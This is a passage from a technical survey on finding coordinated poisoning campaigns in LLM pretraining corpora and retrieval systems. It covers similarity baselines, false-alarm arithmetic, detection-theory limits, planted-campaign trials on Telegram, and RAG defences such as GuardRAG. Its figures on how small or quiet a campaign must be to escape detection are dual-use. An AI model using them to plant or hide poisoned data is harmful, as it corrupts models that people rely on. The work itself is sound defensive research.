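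Alrashed and Orabona treat repetition across corpora as a sign of quality, because it means that several teams with different filters chose to keep the page. They combined existing web corpora in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi and selected documents found in at least two of them. An Arabic model trained on this selection scored 4.5% higher than one trained on the best single corpus. But many such corpora draw on the same Common Crawl archive, so a planted page fluent enough to pass several sets of filters would also look as if several teams had endorsed it.

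The pipeline behind *Fine PT-PT Web* is probably the most useful of these to a defender, because it can keep every duplicate and label it with the identity and size of its cluster. At 8 bytes each for the document and cluster numbers, labels for the 12.7 billion documents that entered MinHash in the *Olmo 3* pipeline would fill only about 200 gigabytes. With the pages' addresses and crawl dates, a defender could check whether a cluster had appeared within a few weeks on sites that had never covered the subject before. MinHash labels would cover only pages with similar wording, so a developer would also have to save the semantic clusters to find the heater campaign this way.

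## Measurements of how much innocent web text looks alike

A developer who saved every semantic cluster in a corpus might well capture the heater campaign, along with millions of harmless groups of similar pages. Ruling out the harmless groups may be harder than flagging the campaign. The difficulty depends on how much innocent text looks alike, which researchers have measured for several kinds of web page.

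### Crowding in a large corpus

Kazdan and colleagues measured how similarity changes as a corpus grows, using deduplicated educational web pages from the FineWeb corpora. They drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million pages from their roughly 190 million embedded pages and calculated the distance between each page and its nearest neighbour in the sample, defined as 1 minus the pair's cosine similarity.

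If embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, the average gap would shrink according to a power law:

average gap ∝ N^(−2/d)

N is the number of pages, and d is the number of dimensions in which the embeddings vary. If d were 20, a sample ten times larger would have an average gap about a fifth smaller.

The smaller samples fitted a power law well. Up to about a million pages, nearest-neighbour similarity rose by a similar amount each time the sample grew tenfold. Above 10 million pages it rose much faster, so the largest samples contained far more close neighbours than expected from the smaller ones.

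Part of the reason is probably that small samples separate pages from their duplicates. Suppose a page has exactly one semantic duplicate among the 190 million pages. A sample of 1 million that includes the page has a 0.5% chance of also including the duplicate, while a sample of 100 million has a 53% chance. A developer who tunes a similarity threshold on a million pages could therefore get many more false matches on the full corpus.

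Text written by language models starts to look alike at a smaller corpus size than ordinary web text does. Kazdan and colleagues repeated the measurement on the 44 million synthetic pages released with *Recycling the Web*, and the break from the power law came at about a tenth of the size. Developers who rewrite web pages before training may therefore be making campaigns harder to find.

All these measurements rely on one embedding model, which the team acknowledges doesn't spread texts evenly. The embeddings of educational pages may also be closer together or farther apart than those of other web pages.

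### News, templates and product text

Many news articles look alike for ordinary commercial reasons. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) ran MinHash on 200,000 English articles that 6,877 outlets published between 2017 and 2019. Of these, 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and missed many copies. The matching articles formed 12,243 groups, 835 of which spanned six or more outlets.

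The team classified 150 of the matching pairs:

| Why the articles matched | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both outlets ran the same news-agency story | 52 |
| One media group shared the article among its titles | 40 |
| Both outlets licensed the same column or other content | 22 |
| Both outlets reproduced the same press release | 8 |
| One site republished the other's article | 1 |
| The stories differed but shared boilerplate, such as login text | 27 |

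An AI assistant drafted these labels. Two of the researchers then labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts, and their labels mostly matched the assistant's. Boilerplate is the easiest of these causes to deal with. When the team deleted every line found in at least 20 articles, the share of matches reflecting real copying rose from 82% to 97%. But nearly all the remaining matches would still be false alarms for a defender looking for hidden campaigns.

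Templates produce much larger groups. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* lists the eight largest near-duplicate groups in its corpus, each with hundreds of thousands of pages. One is an online shop's disability notice with varying phone numbers. Another is a block of shop text that appears on more than 80 domains, so text can be innocent even when it is spread across many websites. *Zyda-2* (2024) reports a group of nearly a million low-quality pages, apparently advertisements, that had passed the quality filter of the DataComp-LM corpus.

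Some of these pages differ only trivially. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) describes clusters in C4 from a phone-lookup site with a separate page for each number, and others whose pages rearrange the same keywords, probably to attract search engines. *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025) found groups of official decisions with very similar embeddings, which it attributes to administrative templates and legally required wording.

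Very short documents are the most likely to have copies. In the ClimbMix corpus, *CMASS* (2026) found exact copies of 19.7% of documents with fewer than 32 tokens, but only 0.3% of those with more than 16,384. Ignoring very short documents would avoid many harmless matches without discarding full-length pages like those in the heater campaign.

### Separate reports of the same event

Two journalists who cover the same fire will write similar articles without copying each other. Metales and colleagues tested whether software can tell such articles from reworded copies. They had three language models rewrite 200 news articles, and MinHash linked none of the 600 rewrites to their originals. They then tried other methods on the rewrites by one of the models, setting each method's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of a comparison set of articles from other outlets:

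| Method | Rewrites found |
|---|---|
| MPNet, an older embedding model | 46% |
| Gemini embedding model | 61% |
| GTE-large embedding model | 75% |
| Overlap of names, dates and numbers | 91% |

The comparison set was easier than it should have been. The team checked 40 of its pairs by hand and found that only 11 were independent reports of the same event, while 21 were about different events. The embedding models were worse at separating rewrites from the 11 confirmed pairs than from the full set, so their false-alarm rate on independent reports of the same event may be above 5%.

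Even a 5% error rate produces many false links when software compares every pair. A hundred independent reports of one event form 4,950 pairs, and 5% of those is about 250 false links, so each report is falsely linked to about five others on average. If the errors were random, joining linked articles into clusters would put nearly all the reports into one group.

Comparing names and numbers works well when a model has rewritten a single article and kept its facts, but it flagged only 17% of 63 pairs of articles that journalists had written from a common source, such as a press release. The heater pages don't even have a common source text. Metales and colleagues say that outlets that coordinate on a false claim without copying each other remain an open problem.

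### Translated and AI-written pages

Machine translation spreads the same content across languages. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, collected 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages that had a translation elsewhere on the web. Of these, 57.1% belonged to groups of translations covering three or more languages. In the crawls, 9.4% of distinct English sentences and 17.5% of distinct French sentences had at least one translation.

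Sentences that existed in eight or more languages were shorter and more poorly translated than those in only two. They were also more often conversation or opinion (40% against 23%). Most of a sample of these came from low-quality articles, such as tips for new boat owners, that publishers had probably translated in bulk to earn advertising money. A multilingual embedding model could group such articles as tightly as the documents in a poisoning campaign.

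The study counts sentences in crawls from 2017 to 2020, so it doesn't give the share of whole pages that are translations. Developers now add translations of their own, such as the 4.8 trillion tokens in 36 languages that *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) produced from English web text. A defender could avoid most of these matches by searching one language at a time, but would then miss links between a campaign's pages in different languages.

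AI-written text is a newer reason that innocent pages look alike. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million Common Crawl pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected the results for the detectors' known errors. They estimate that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of pages in August 2026, and that this share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share was 11.6% on the best-connected domains and 27.5% on the worst-connected, which include small businesses and personal sites. Many of the 200 heater sites would be in the worst-connected group.

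New pages contain more AI text than old ones. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English-language websites saved by the Internet Archive. By mid-2025, about 35% of new sites were at least partly written by AI, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. Pew Research Center also found 35% for pages in the July 2026 crawl with a publication date after ChatGPT's release.

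Dolezal and colleagues also found that AI-generated sites were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than human-written ones, according to heise online's *Study*. Site owners who use AI could therefore produce something very like the heater campaign by accident. If hundreds of them asked the same chatbot for a guide to portable heaters, and its answers happened to favor Brand A, they would publish differently worded pages with the same conclusion without knowing of each other.

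Signs of AI authorship therefore don't help much. Even if AI had written all 250 heater pages and the detector made no mistakes, discarding human-written pages would still leave about a quarter of all pages to search.

### An illustration of false alarms

The consequences for a detector are easiest to see with made-up numbers. Suppose a corpus contains 20 million clusters, of which 20 are campaigns. In a pool the size of Olmo 3's, that would be about 500 pages per cluster. A detector with 90% recall finds 18 of the campaigns. If it also flags 0.1% of the innocent clusters, it raises about 20,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in about 1,100 is correct. The result depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate:

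| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Campaigns found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200,000 | 18 | 0.009% |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 18 | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 18 | 0.9% |
| 0.0001% | 20 | 18 | 47% |

Checking 20,000 alarms at half an hour per cluster would take one person about five years. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would find two more campaigns but wouldn't reduce the number of alarms to check.

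A second test could make the list of flagged clusters much shorter. If it also had 90% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and its errors were independent of the first test's, both tests would flag about 16 campaigns and 20 innocent clusters. However, real errors are likely to overlap. Tests of wording and timing would both flag a syndicated column, because the same text appears on many sites on the same day.

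False alarms matter less to a developer who only wants to keep campaigns out of the training data. Deleting every flagged cluster would remove just 0.1% of the innocent ones. But genuine complaints about a dangerous heater would be among the innocent clusters most likely to be deleted, and a model should probably learn from them.

### When 250 extra pages stand out

A defender could also watch for sudden increases in how many pages make a claim. Suppose that each new crawl normally contains L pages making claims like the campaign's. If people write these pages independently and at a steady rate, the number per crawl has a standard deviation of about √L. At L = 400 the standard deviation is 20, so 250 extra pages are an increase of 12.5 standard deviations, which chance would practically never produce. At L = 1,000,000 the standard deviation is 1,000, so the same 250 pages are an increase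 of only a quarter of a standard deviation, well within normal variation.

Real variation is larger because news comes in bursts. A cold spell or a product recall makes many people write about heaters in the same week. Watanabe, Sano and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical properties of fluctuations of time series representing appearances of words*, measured this effect in about three billion Japanese blog posts by counting how often each of 1,771 adjectives appeared per day. They explain the results with a model in which the underlying rate of writing itself goes up and down. In simplified form:

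variance ≈ L + (c × L)²

The standard deviation is the square root of this, and c is the typical size of the swings in the rate. The first term dominates for rare words, so their counts vary by about √L. The second term dominates for common words, and even the steadiest varied by about 2% of their average (c = 0.021). The swings were larger around events such as the 2010 World Cup and the 2011 earthquake.

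Adjectives are probably steadier than claims about products. The table shows how many standard deviations 250 extra pages would amount to with no swings in the rate, with Watanabe and colleagues' 2.1%, and with an assumed 20% for a subject that follows the news:

| Usual number of pages (L) | No swings | Swings of 2.1% | Swings of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.12 |
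| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.001 |

Three standard deviations would be convincing if a defender were testing one claim, but not if they were testing 20 million. If the counts followed a bell curve, about 27,000 of 20 million innocent claims would exceed that level by chance. To expect only one false alarm, a defender would need a threshold of about 5.3 standard deviations. A campaign of 250 would then be detectable only if L were below about 2,200 with no swings, 1,400 with swings of 2.1%, or 220 with swings of 20%. The real limits are probably lower, because bursts make extreme counts more common than they would be under a bell curve.

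Rare subjects are therefore much easier to watch, while a popular subject can hide a campaign completely. Counting pages that make a narrower claim, such as "Brand A heaters are safer than Brand B heaters", instead of all pages about heater safety would help because it makes L smaller. A defender would then have more claims to watch, but going from 20 million claims to 2 billion raises the threshold only from about 5.3 to 6.1 standard deviations. Sorting pages by what they claim is harder, since embeddings mostly capture the subject.

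Pew Research Center found a publication date in the code of only 10% to 15% of pages, so a defender counting by date would mostly have to use the date the crawler first saw each page.

### Small groups in large networks

Statisticians have studied a more general version of the problem. Imagine a network in which every page is a point and a line joins any two pages with similar embeddings. A campaign would be a small group with unusually many lines inside it. Arias-Castro and Verzelen (2013), in *Community Detection in Random Networks*, worked out when it is possible to detect such a group if all other lines fall at random. Let N be the number of pages, n the size of the group, p₀ the chance that a line joins two ordinary pages, and p₁ the chance that one joins two pages in the group. For groups that are small compared with the network, detection is possible in principle if:

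n × H / (2 ln(N/n)) > 1

H = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

H measures how far apart the two probabilities are. The logarithm in the first line grows with the size of the network because a larger network has more places where a dense group could arise by chance.

In a hypothetical corpus of 190 million pages, 250 belong to a campaign, and 10% of the pairs within the campaign are similar enough to be joined by a line. If 1% of ordinary pairs are also joined, the ratio is 1.3 and the campaign is detectable. If 5% are, the ratio is 0.19 and no method can reliably detect the campaign. These figures are rough because the formula strictly applies only as networks become infinitely large.

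The web covers some subjects more densely than others. Bogerd, Castro and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting a planted community in an inhomogeneous random graph*, allow for this by comparing the number of lines in a group with the number expected in that part of the network. Their condition gives almost the same ratios for this example, 1.3 and 0.18. So the same 250 pages could be detectable on a quiet subject and undetectable on a busy one, much as in the counting example.

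These results show only what can be done in principle, because the test behind them examines every possible group, and there are about 10¹⁵⁷⁷ ways to choose 250 pages from 190 million. *Spectral recovery of a planted triangle-dense subgraph* (2026) studies faster methods for finding a group that contains unusually many triangles, which are sets of three pages that are all similar to each other. If the chances of a line stay fixed as the network grows, a fast method can find groups larger than roughly √N, which is about 13,800 for 190 million pages. There is evidence that no fast method can find much smaller ones.

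This limit matters most when ordinary pages are often similar to each other. If ordinary pages were almost never similar, simple clustering would find the campaign. The theory is also too optimistic in one respect, because its random networks contain no natural groups. On the real web, a search for dense groups would find templates and news agency stories long before it found the heater pages.

Still, the √N rule suggests that a defender might bring a small campaign within reach of fast methods by first dividing the corpus into narrow subjects, then removing known templates and syndicated text from each. A group of 250 pages, for example, reaches √N in a network of about 62,500 pages.

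## Trials in which researchers planted a campaign and tried to find it

Planting a campaign in real text and checking whether a detector finds it is a more direct test than using formulas for random networks. Researchers know which texts they planted, so they can measure recall and false alarms instead of estimating them. Published trials cover messaging channels, small training sets, and the few pages a chatbot fetches to answer a question.

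### Planted campaigns on Telegram

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) ran the most thorough trial in *TeleTwin*. They collected 1.07 million messages from Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast posts to subscribers. The messages came from 195 public channels that covered the Israel–Gaza and Iran–Israel conflicts between March and August 2025. They then added invented channels to their copy of the data, without posting anything on Telegram.

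Each of the 20 campaigns had 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. For each channel, a language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day in the style of a real channel, plus one or four posts that pushed the campaign's claim. All the claims were fictional. Some named an invented organisation, such as a relief group accused of diverting aid convoys, and others were vague rumours. The campaigns also differed in wording, language, timing, use of links, and whether they ran in a calm fortnight or at the height of the Iran–Israel war.

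Five detectors scored every channel. Four counted matching posts on pairs of channels. A match is the same text or the same link within an hour, or similar words or similar embeddings within six hours. The embedding model covers English and Russian. The fifth detector looked for channels that posted in the same two minutes more often than expected from their activity.

The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen campaign channel scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5. Each campaign had ten channels and four campaign posts per channel per day unless the table lists other values.

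| Planted campaign | Same text | Same link | Same time | Similar words | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies with a link, within five minutes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases, within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| The same, half in Russian | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases over six hours, 5 channels | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
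| Paraphrases over six hours, 20 channels | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases over six hours, in wartime | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases of a vague claim | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases of a vague claim, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| A vague claim in each channel's own voice, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

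The detectors for identical text, shared links and timing each worked only when the campaign left that trace. The word-overlap detector still partly worked on paraphrased text, but did worse against small campaigns and vague claims. The detector that compared meaning found every campaign that posted four times a day, including the bilingual ones.

It was not useful for finding the quiet campaigns, despite its score of 0.94. With 195 real channels, that score means about 12 rank above a typical campaign channel. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found one from the paraphrase campaign. The researchers generated three versions of the campaign written in each channel's own voice, and the top-ten lists for all three contained one campaign channel in total.

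### Loud and quiet campaigns

The way the detectors add up matches explains why volume mattered so much. For two channels with nᵢ and nⱼ posts and c matching pairs of posts between them, the strength of their tie is:

tie = c / √(nᵢ × nⱼ)

A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. A loud campaign channel published 98 posts a week, 28 of them about the claim. If each of the 28 matched its counterpart on another campaign channel and nothing else matched, the tie would be 28/98, or 0.29, and five such ties would add up to 1.43. A quiet campaign channel published 77 posts a week, 7 of them about the claim, so it would score 0.45 by the same calculation. Among 100 real channels over one week, the median score was 0.14, and a tenth scored above 0.44, which is about what a quiet campaign channel would score.

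Dividing by the number of posts is essential. In early tests without it, Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that large news channels outranked the campaign, because outlets covering the same events publish many similar posts. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) examines this choice by comparing four null models (assumptions about how much similarity to expect without coordination) on 26 information operations. It finds that the predicted limits of detection depend on which model the analyst picks.

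The heater campaign would leave a weaker signal than anything in the Telegram trial. Most of its 200 sites carry a single campaign page. If each site has 100 pages in total, the tie between two sites is 1/100 and the score is 0.05, well below that of a typical honest Telegram channel. A detector for web pages would have to count weak ties across many sites instead of a few strong ones. It also could not use the six-hour window, since crawl data rarely include publication times. Comparing pages over months instead would produce more innocent matches.

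Real campaigns may be easier to find than the planted ones. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) reports that coordinated accounts during the war still relied on copied text and concentrated retweeting. Simple detectors are therefore worth running, though they wouldn't help find the heater pages.

### False alarms by political perspective

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also set each detector's threshold so that it caught 80% of the campaign channels, then counted the real channels it flagged by mistake. For campaigns with four posts a day, the detector based on similarity of meaning flagged at most 0.3% of real channels. For the quiet campaign written in each channel's own voice, it flagged 16.6%, or about 32 real channels alongside 8 from the campaign, a precision of about 20%.

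These mistakes were spread unevenly across types of channel. The detector flagged 30% of alternative geopolitics channels, 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran. It flagged 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones, and no Israeli ones. The groups with high rates mostly relay the same agencies or repeat each other, so their posts are similar even without a hidden campaign.

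The unevenness doesn't always run in the same direction. In wartime, the word-overlap detector flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) but only 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. With so few Israeli channels, the exact figures mean little, but a developer who deleted every flagged source could clearly change the balance of viewpoints in a corpus. To notice this, the developer would have to count false alarms separately for each community, because the total would not reveal it.

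### Why every detector failed in the simulation

The researchers also simulated the Telegram network. A language model played 100 of the channels, reacting to the real posts of 20 official and state-run channels and to each other. When the researchers planted campaigns there, no detector worked. Detection by similarity of meaning scored between 0.57 and 0.61, and catching 80% of the campaign channels meant flagging 62 to 72 of the 120 others.

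The main reason was that the simulated channels were too alike. Their median score was 6.1, compared with 0.14 for the real channels. (A score can exceed 1 because one post can match several on the other channel.) One model had written all the simulated posts in response to the same headlines, so the whole network looked like a coordinated campaign.

The campaign channels also published 45.5 ordinary posts a day in the simulation instead of 10. By the same calculation, this alone would reduce a loud channel's score from 1.43 to about 0.40, slightly below a quiet channel's. The campaigns might therefore have been hard to find even against a realistic background. Antonakaki and Ioannidis think the uniform background mattered much more, but they did not test the two causes separately.

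A web written almost entirely by one model is an extreme case, but similarity of meaning may become a weaker signal if AI text makes up a growing share of web pages, as Visokay and colleagues estimate. The result also suggests that testing a detector on synthetic web pages could be misleading, because a background that is too uniform could make a good detector look useless.

The detector in the simulation also mistook ordinary channels for part of the campaign. Some ordinary channels received the campaign's posts in their feeds, and in each run 10 to 15 ordinary channels then restated the claim in posts of their own. The detector flagged 6 to 11 of these. The web equivalent would be a blogger who reads one of the heater pages, believes it and repeats it. A developer who only wants to limit the claim's influence might not mind removing that blog, but an investigator who relied on the flag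 would accuse the wrong person.

### Poisoned pages in retrieval systems

In retrieval-augmented generation, a chatbot fetches documents before answering. An attacker can plant documents that give a wrong answer to a particular question, and several defences look for groups of such documents among those fetched.

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) splits the fetched pages into two clusters by their embeddings. It removes a cluster if its pages are very similar in both meaning and wording. The chatbot then compares the remaining pages with information from its training and discards information that conflicts.

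The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter model gave the attacker's answer to questions from Natural Questions, a standard test set, when it normally fetched five pages per question:

| Planted pages per question | No defence | Clustering only | Clustering and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |

Clustering works when there are several planted pages. A single page has no others to cluster with, so most of the protection comes from the second step, which relies on the model's own knowledge. That step would be little help to a corpus builder, because an existing model may have no reliable knowledge of which heater is safer.

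The method also discards unpoisoned pages. With no attack and one common embedding model, the clustering step removed between 12% and 33% of them in Zhou and colleagues' three question sets. *CamoDocs* (2026) reports that, on questions about fictional events, the method removed 91% of the fetched documents and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%.

### How GuardRAG finds a planted group

*GuardRAG* uses a more flexible form of clustering:

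1. Fetch ten documents instead of the usual five. If two have a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more, keep only the one that the search engine ranked higher.
2. Measure the distance from each document's embedding to its nearest neighbour and sort these distances. Find the largest jump in the list and use its midpoint as the threshold.
3. Treat each document as its own cluster, then keep merging the two closest clusters until the average distance between them exceeds the threshold. If the threshold is above 0.702, skip the merging.
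4. Score each cluster of three or more documents. The score is higher for clusters that are relevant to the question, large and tightly packed. Remove the cluster with the highest score.

One test question asked what title a football statistics organisation gave Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. Five planted passages contained the false answer "World's Best Defender", although he was a goalkeeper. Their nearest-neighbour distances ran from 0.319 to 0.362, while those of the other five passages started at 0.611. With the threshold at 0.486, the midpoint of that gap, the planted passages formed one cluster and the others stayed separate. The method removed the cluster, and the chatbot answered correctly.

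This pattern was very common. Planted texts were nearly always closer to each other than to honest ones, and in 862 of 900 cases, across three kinds of attack and three question sets, all of them fell into a single cluster. The next table shows how often two models gave the attacker's answer, with five planted texts per question:

| Question set | GPT-4o, no defence | GPT-4o, defended | Llama-2-13B, no defence | Llama-2-13B, defended |
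|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 30% | 8% | 77% | 6% |
| Natural Questions | 40% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| MS MARCO | 23% | 2% | 87% | 8% |

In these tests the filter removed at least 95% of the planted documents and at most 10% of the honest ones. It removed only 72% of the planted documents when the attacker could use feedback from the defence, and the attacker's success rate was 23%. The experiments didn't compare the filter with the method of Zhou and colleagues.

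This method, too, removed honest documents that agreed with each other. When the researchers added paraphrases of correct passages, with no attack, the share of honest documents removed rose from 11% to 36%, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. In another case, the question was which county a Pennsylvania town belongs to. Five planted passages gave one county and four honest ones gave another. The method put all nine in the same cluster because they were about the same town and differed mainly in the answer. It then removed them all, so the chatbot had only an apartment listing to work from.

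### What the question contributes

These results depend heavily on having a question to search with, which a corpus builder looking for an unknown campaign doesn't have. MS MARCO contains 8.8 million documents, so five planted ones are about one in 1.8 million. Among the documents the search engine returns for the question, the planted ones can be as many as five in ten before any clustering begins.

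The planted texts were also unusually alike, because each group gave the same wrong answer to the same question. In one of the attacks on Natural Questions, the average distance between embeddings was 0.376 for planted texts and 0.683 for clean ones. These distances correspond to cosine similarities of about 0.93 and 0.77 (for embeddings of length 1, the similarity at distance d is 1 − d²/2). A parenting story and a buying guide that both favour Brand A would probably be much further apart than these planted texts.

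A defender could make up questions, such as "Which portable heater is safest?", and run the clustering on the documents retrieved for each. This would find a campaign only if a question was close to its subject, and clusters of honest documents would far outnumber planted ones. With no attack, *GuardRAG*'s clustering removed an average of 0.8 documents per question. Since it only removes clusters of three or more, it may have removed a cluster of honest documents for up to about a quarter of the questions. At that rate, a million questions could produce over 250,000 false alarms.

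Other retrieval defences have the same limitation. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) reports finding over 90% of planted documents, with a false alarm rate below 10% after tuning. A 10% rate may be tolerable for ten retrieved pages, but in the Olmo 3 pool it would mean 970 million false alarms.

Searching training data for reworded text works fairly well when the target is known. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for reworded versions of test problems in 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data, including a 1% sample of the pretraining text. They used embeddings to find the texts closest to each problem, then had a language model judge whether each text in a sample of these posed the same task.

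The researchers found semantic duplicates for every problem in a set of basic programming tasks and for 76% of problems in a harder set. For the harder set, the closest text was a semantic duplicate for only 28% of problems, so they had to look well beyond the top result. Standard methods for removing test problems from training data would have missed nearly all of these duplicates. The best single method caught 6.5% of them in the harder set, and a combination of MinHash and shared word sequences caught 0.09%.

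A developer who suspected the heater campaign could search for its claim in the same way. A 1% sample would contain only two or three of the 250 pages, so the search would have to cover the whole corpus. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded their 260 gigabytes in about two days on eight graphics processors. The Olmo 3 web pool has 8.14 trillion tokens, or about 33 terabytes at four bytes per token. Embedding it at the same rate would take about eight days on 256 of these processors.

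### The missing trial

No researchers appear to have published a trial in which they planted reworded documents in an actual pretraining corpus and then tried to find them. Graf and colleagues came closest with their experiment on brand preferences, but they measured only the effect on models and did not try to detect the planted texts.

Trials on smaller training sets give mixed results. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a search for 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones. Most of the filters found none, and the best reached an F1 score of 0.378 (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1). These filters look for examples unlike the rest, which is a poor way to find a campaign of ordinary-looking pages. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports much better results for collections of images and captions. The method found 98.4% of the poison and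 wrongly flagged 5.4% of clean examples, but it relies on comparing images with text.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe the auditing of training data as significantly underdeveloped. The open problems they list include finding the data behind a known bad behaviour and keeping false alarms low across trillions of tokens. They calculate that a filter removing 99.9% of poisoned text would force an attacker to plant 1,000 times as much. If a backdoor needs 287,000 tokens, the attacker would have to plant 287 million, which is still only 0.0003% of a corpus of 100 trillion tokens.

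Their calculation assumes that the filter removes the same share of a large campaign as of a small one. That is reasonable for a filter that judges each document separately, but probably too pessimistic for one that looks for groups of related documents. In the Telegram trial, the word-overlap detector's score rose from 0.63 to 0.88 to 0.95 as the paraphrase campaign grew from 5 to 10 to 20 channels. A campaign a thousand times larger would give a group detector far more related documents to compare.

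Banerjee and Aarne recommend government-backed exercises in which security companies try to poison leading models. They also suggest that developers plant known malicious samples to check that nobody has tampered with their filters. A developer could also use planted samples to measure a detector's recall, by adding a few hundred reworded pages to a copy of the corpus and running the detector on it. This would not require training a model, so a large developer could probably repeat the test many times, with campaigns of different sizes and on both widely and rarely covered subjects.

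## Observed practice on social platforms and news websites

Researchers have also run detectors on real posts and articles, where nobody knows for certain who is coordinating with whom. Most of this work covers social media, where companies have been removing covert campaigns and publishing lists of the accounts involved since about 2018. A smaller number of studies group articles from thousands of news websites by story, which is closer to searching a pretraining corpus.

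### Linking accounts by what they share

Most detectors for social media assume that unconnected people rarely do the same unusual things. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, turned this assumption into a general method:

1. Choose a trait that coordinated accounts might share, such as links, images or posting times. Leave out accounts with too little activity to judge.
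2. Record which accounts have which traits, and give rare traits more weight.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Keep only the strongest ties, and read off the groups of accounts that are still connected.

A common choice of weight is:

weight = ln(number of accounts / number of accounts with the trait)

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 accounts, and three of them, P, Q and R, each posted two links:

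| Link | Accounts that posted it | Weight | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A big news story | 500 | 0.69 | yes | – | yes |
| A weather forecast | 100 | 2.30 | – | yes | yes |
| A heater shop | 5 | 5.30 | yes | yes | – |

Every pair has one link in common, so without weights each pair would have a cosine similarity of 0.5. With weights, the similarity of P and Q is 5.30² / (5.34 × 5.78), or 0.91. For Q and R it is 0.38, and for P and R it is 0.04. A threshold of 0.5 would keep only the connection between P and Q, who both linked to the obscure shop.

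The team applied the method to five sets of Twitter data, using a different trait for each. For accounts discussing the Hong Kong protests, they compared images and kept the strongest 1% of links between accounts. This left one group supporting the protests and two opposing them, with 315 accounts in total. For posts about cryptocurrencies, they looked for accounts repeatedly active in the same half-hour periods. They found groups talking up the price of particular coins, along with much unrelated spam and advertising.

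Pacheco and colleagues also expected that someone might use a language model to paraphrase a campaign's posts. They guessed that the paraphrases would still carry the same hashtags, so they linked accounts that used an identical sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. Over about three months, this method identified 1,809 accounts. The largest single-day group had 404 accounts, all posting through an app that sent messages about gun control on its users' behalf.

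The heater pages have no hashtags, but a campaign usually has to keep something constant to serve its purpose. A campaign to sell heaters, for example, might keep a link to the same shop.

### Adding text and combining signals

Later tools also checked for similar wording or meaning. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes one that connects accounts if they repost the same post, write identical or similar text, share the same link or reply to the same post.

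Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, compared text embeddings with other traits on 49 million tweets. The tweets came from accounts that Twitter had removed as part of state-backed campaigns in six countries or regions, and from ordinary accounts. Two accounts got a text tie if they had posted at least one pair of tweets with similar embeddings within a year. The scores have the same meaning as in the Telegram trial, so guessing would give 0.5:

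| Trait | With settings from earlier studies | With the best settings found |
|---|---|---|
| Same links | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Same reposts | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Same sequence of hashtags | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Quick reposts of the same accounts | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Similar text | 0.47 | 0.52 |

On Twitter, similar text was hardly better than guessing, although similarity of meaning was the best signal in the Telegram trial. The choice of ordinary accounts may explain much of the difference. These accounts had used the same hashtags as the campaigns, so they wrote about the same subjects and could easily produce one similar pair of tweets in a year by chance. The Telegram detector counted only matches within six hours and adjusted for how much each channel posted. A defender searching for the heater campaign would be closer to the Twitter case, because honest pages would cover the same subject and posting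 times would be unreliable.

Two changes brought the average score much higher, to 0.83. The team merged the five networks, joining two accounts if any of the traits linked them. They also stopped looking for strong ties and instead scored each account by its centrality, which is high when an account has ties to many well-connected accounts. Across the separate networks, the switch to centrality raised precision by an average of 0.42 and left recall about the same.

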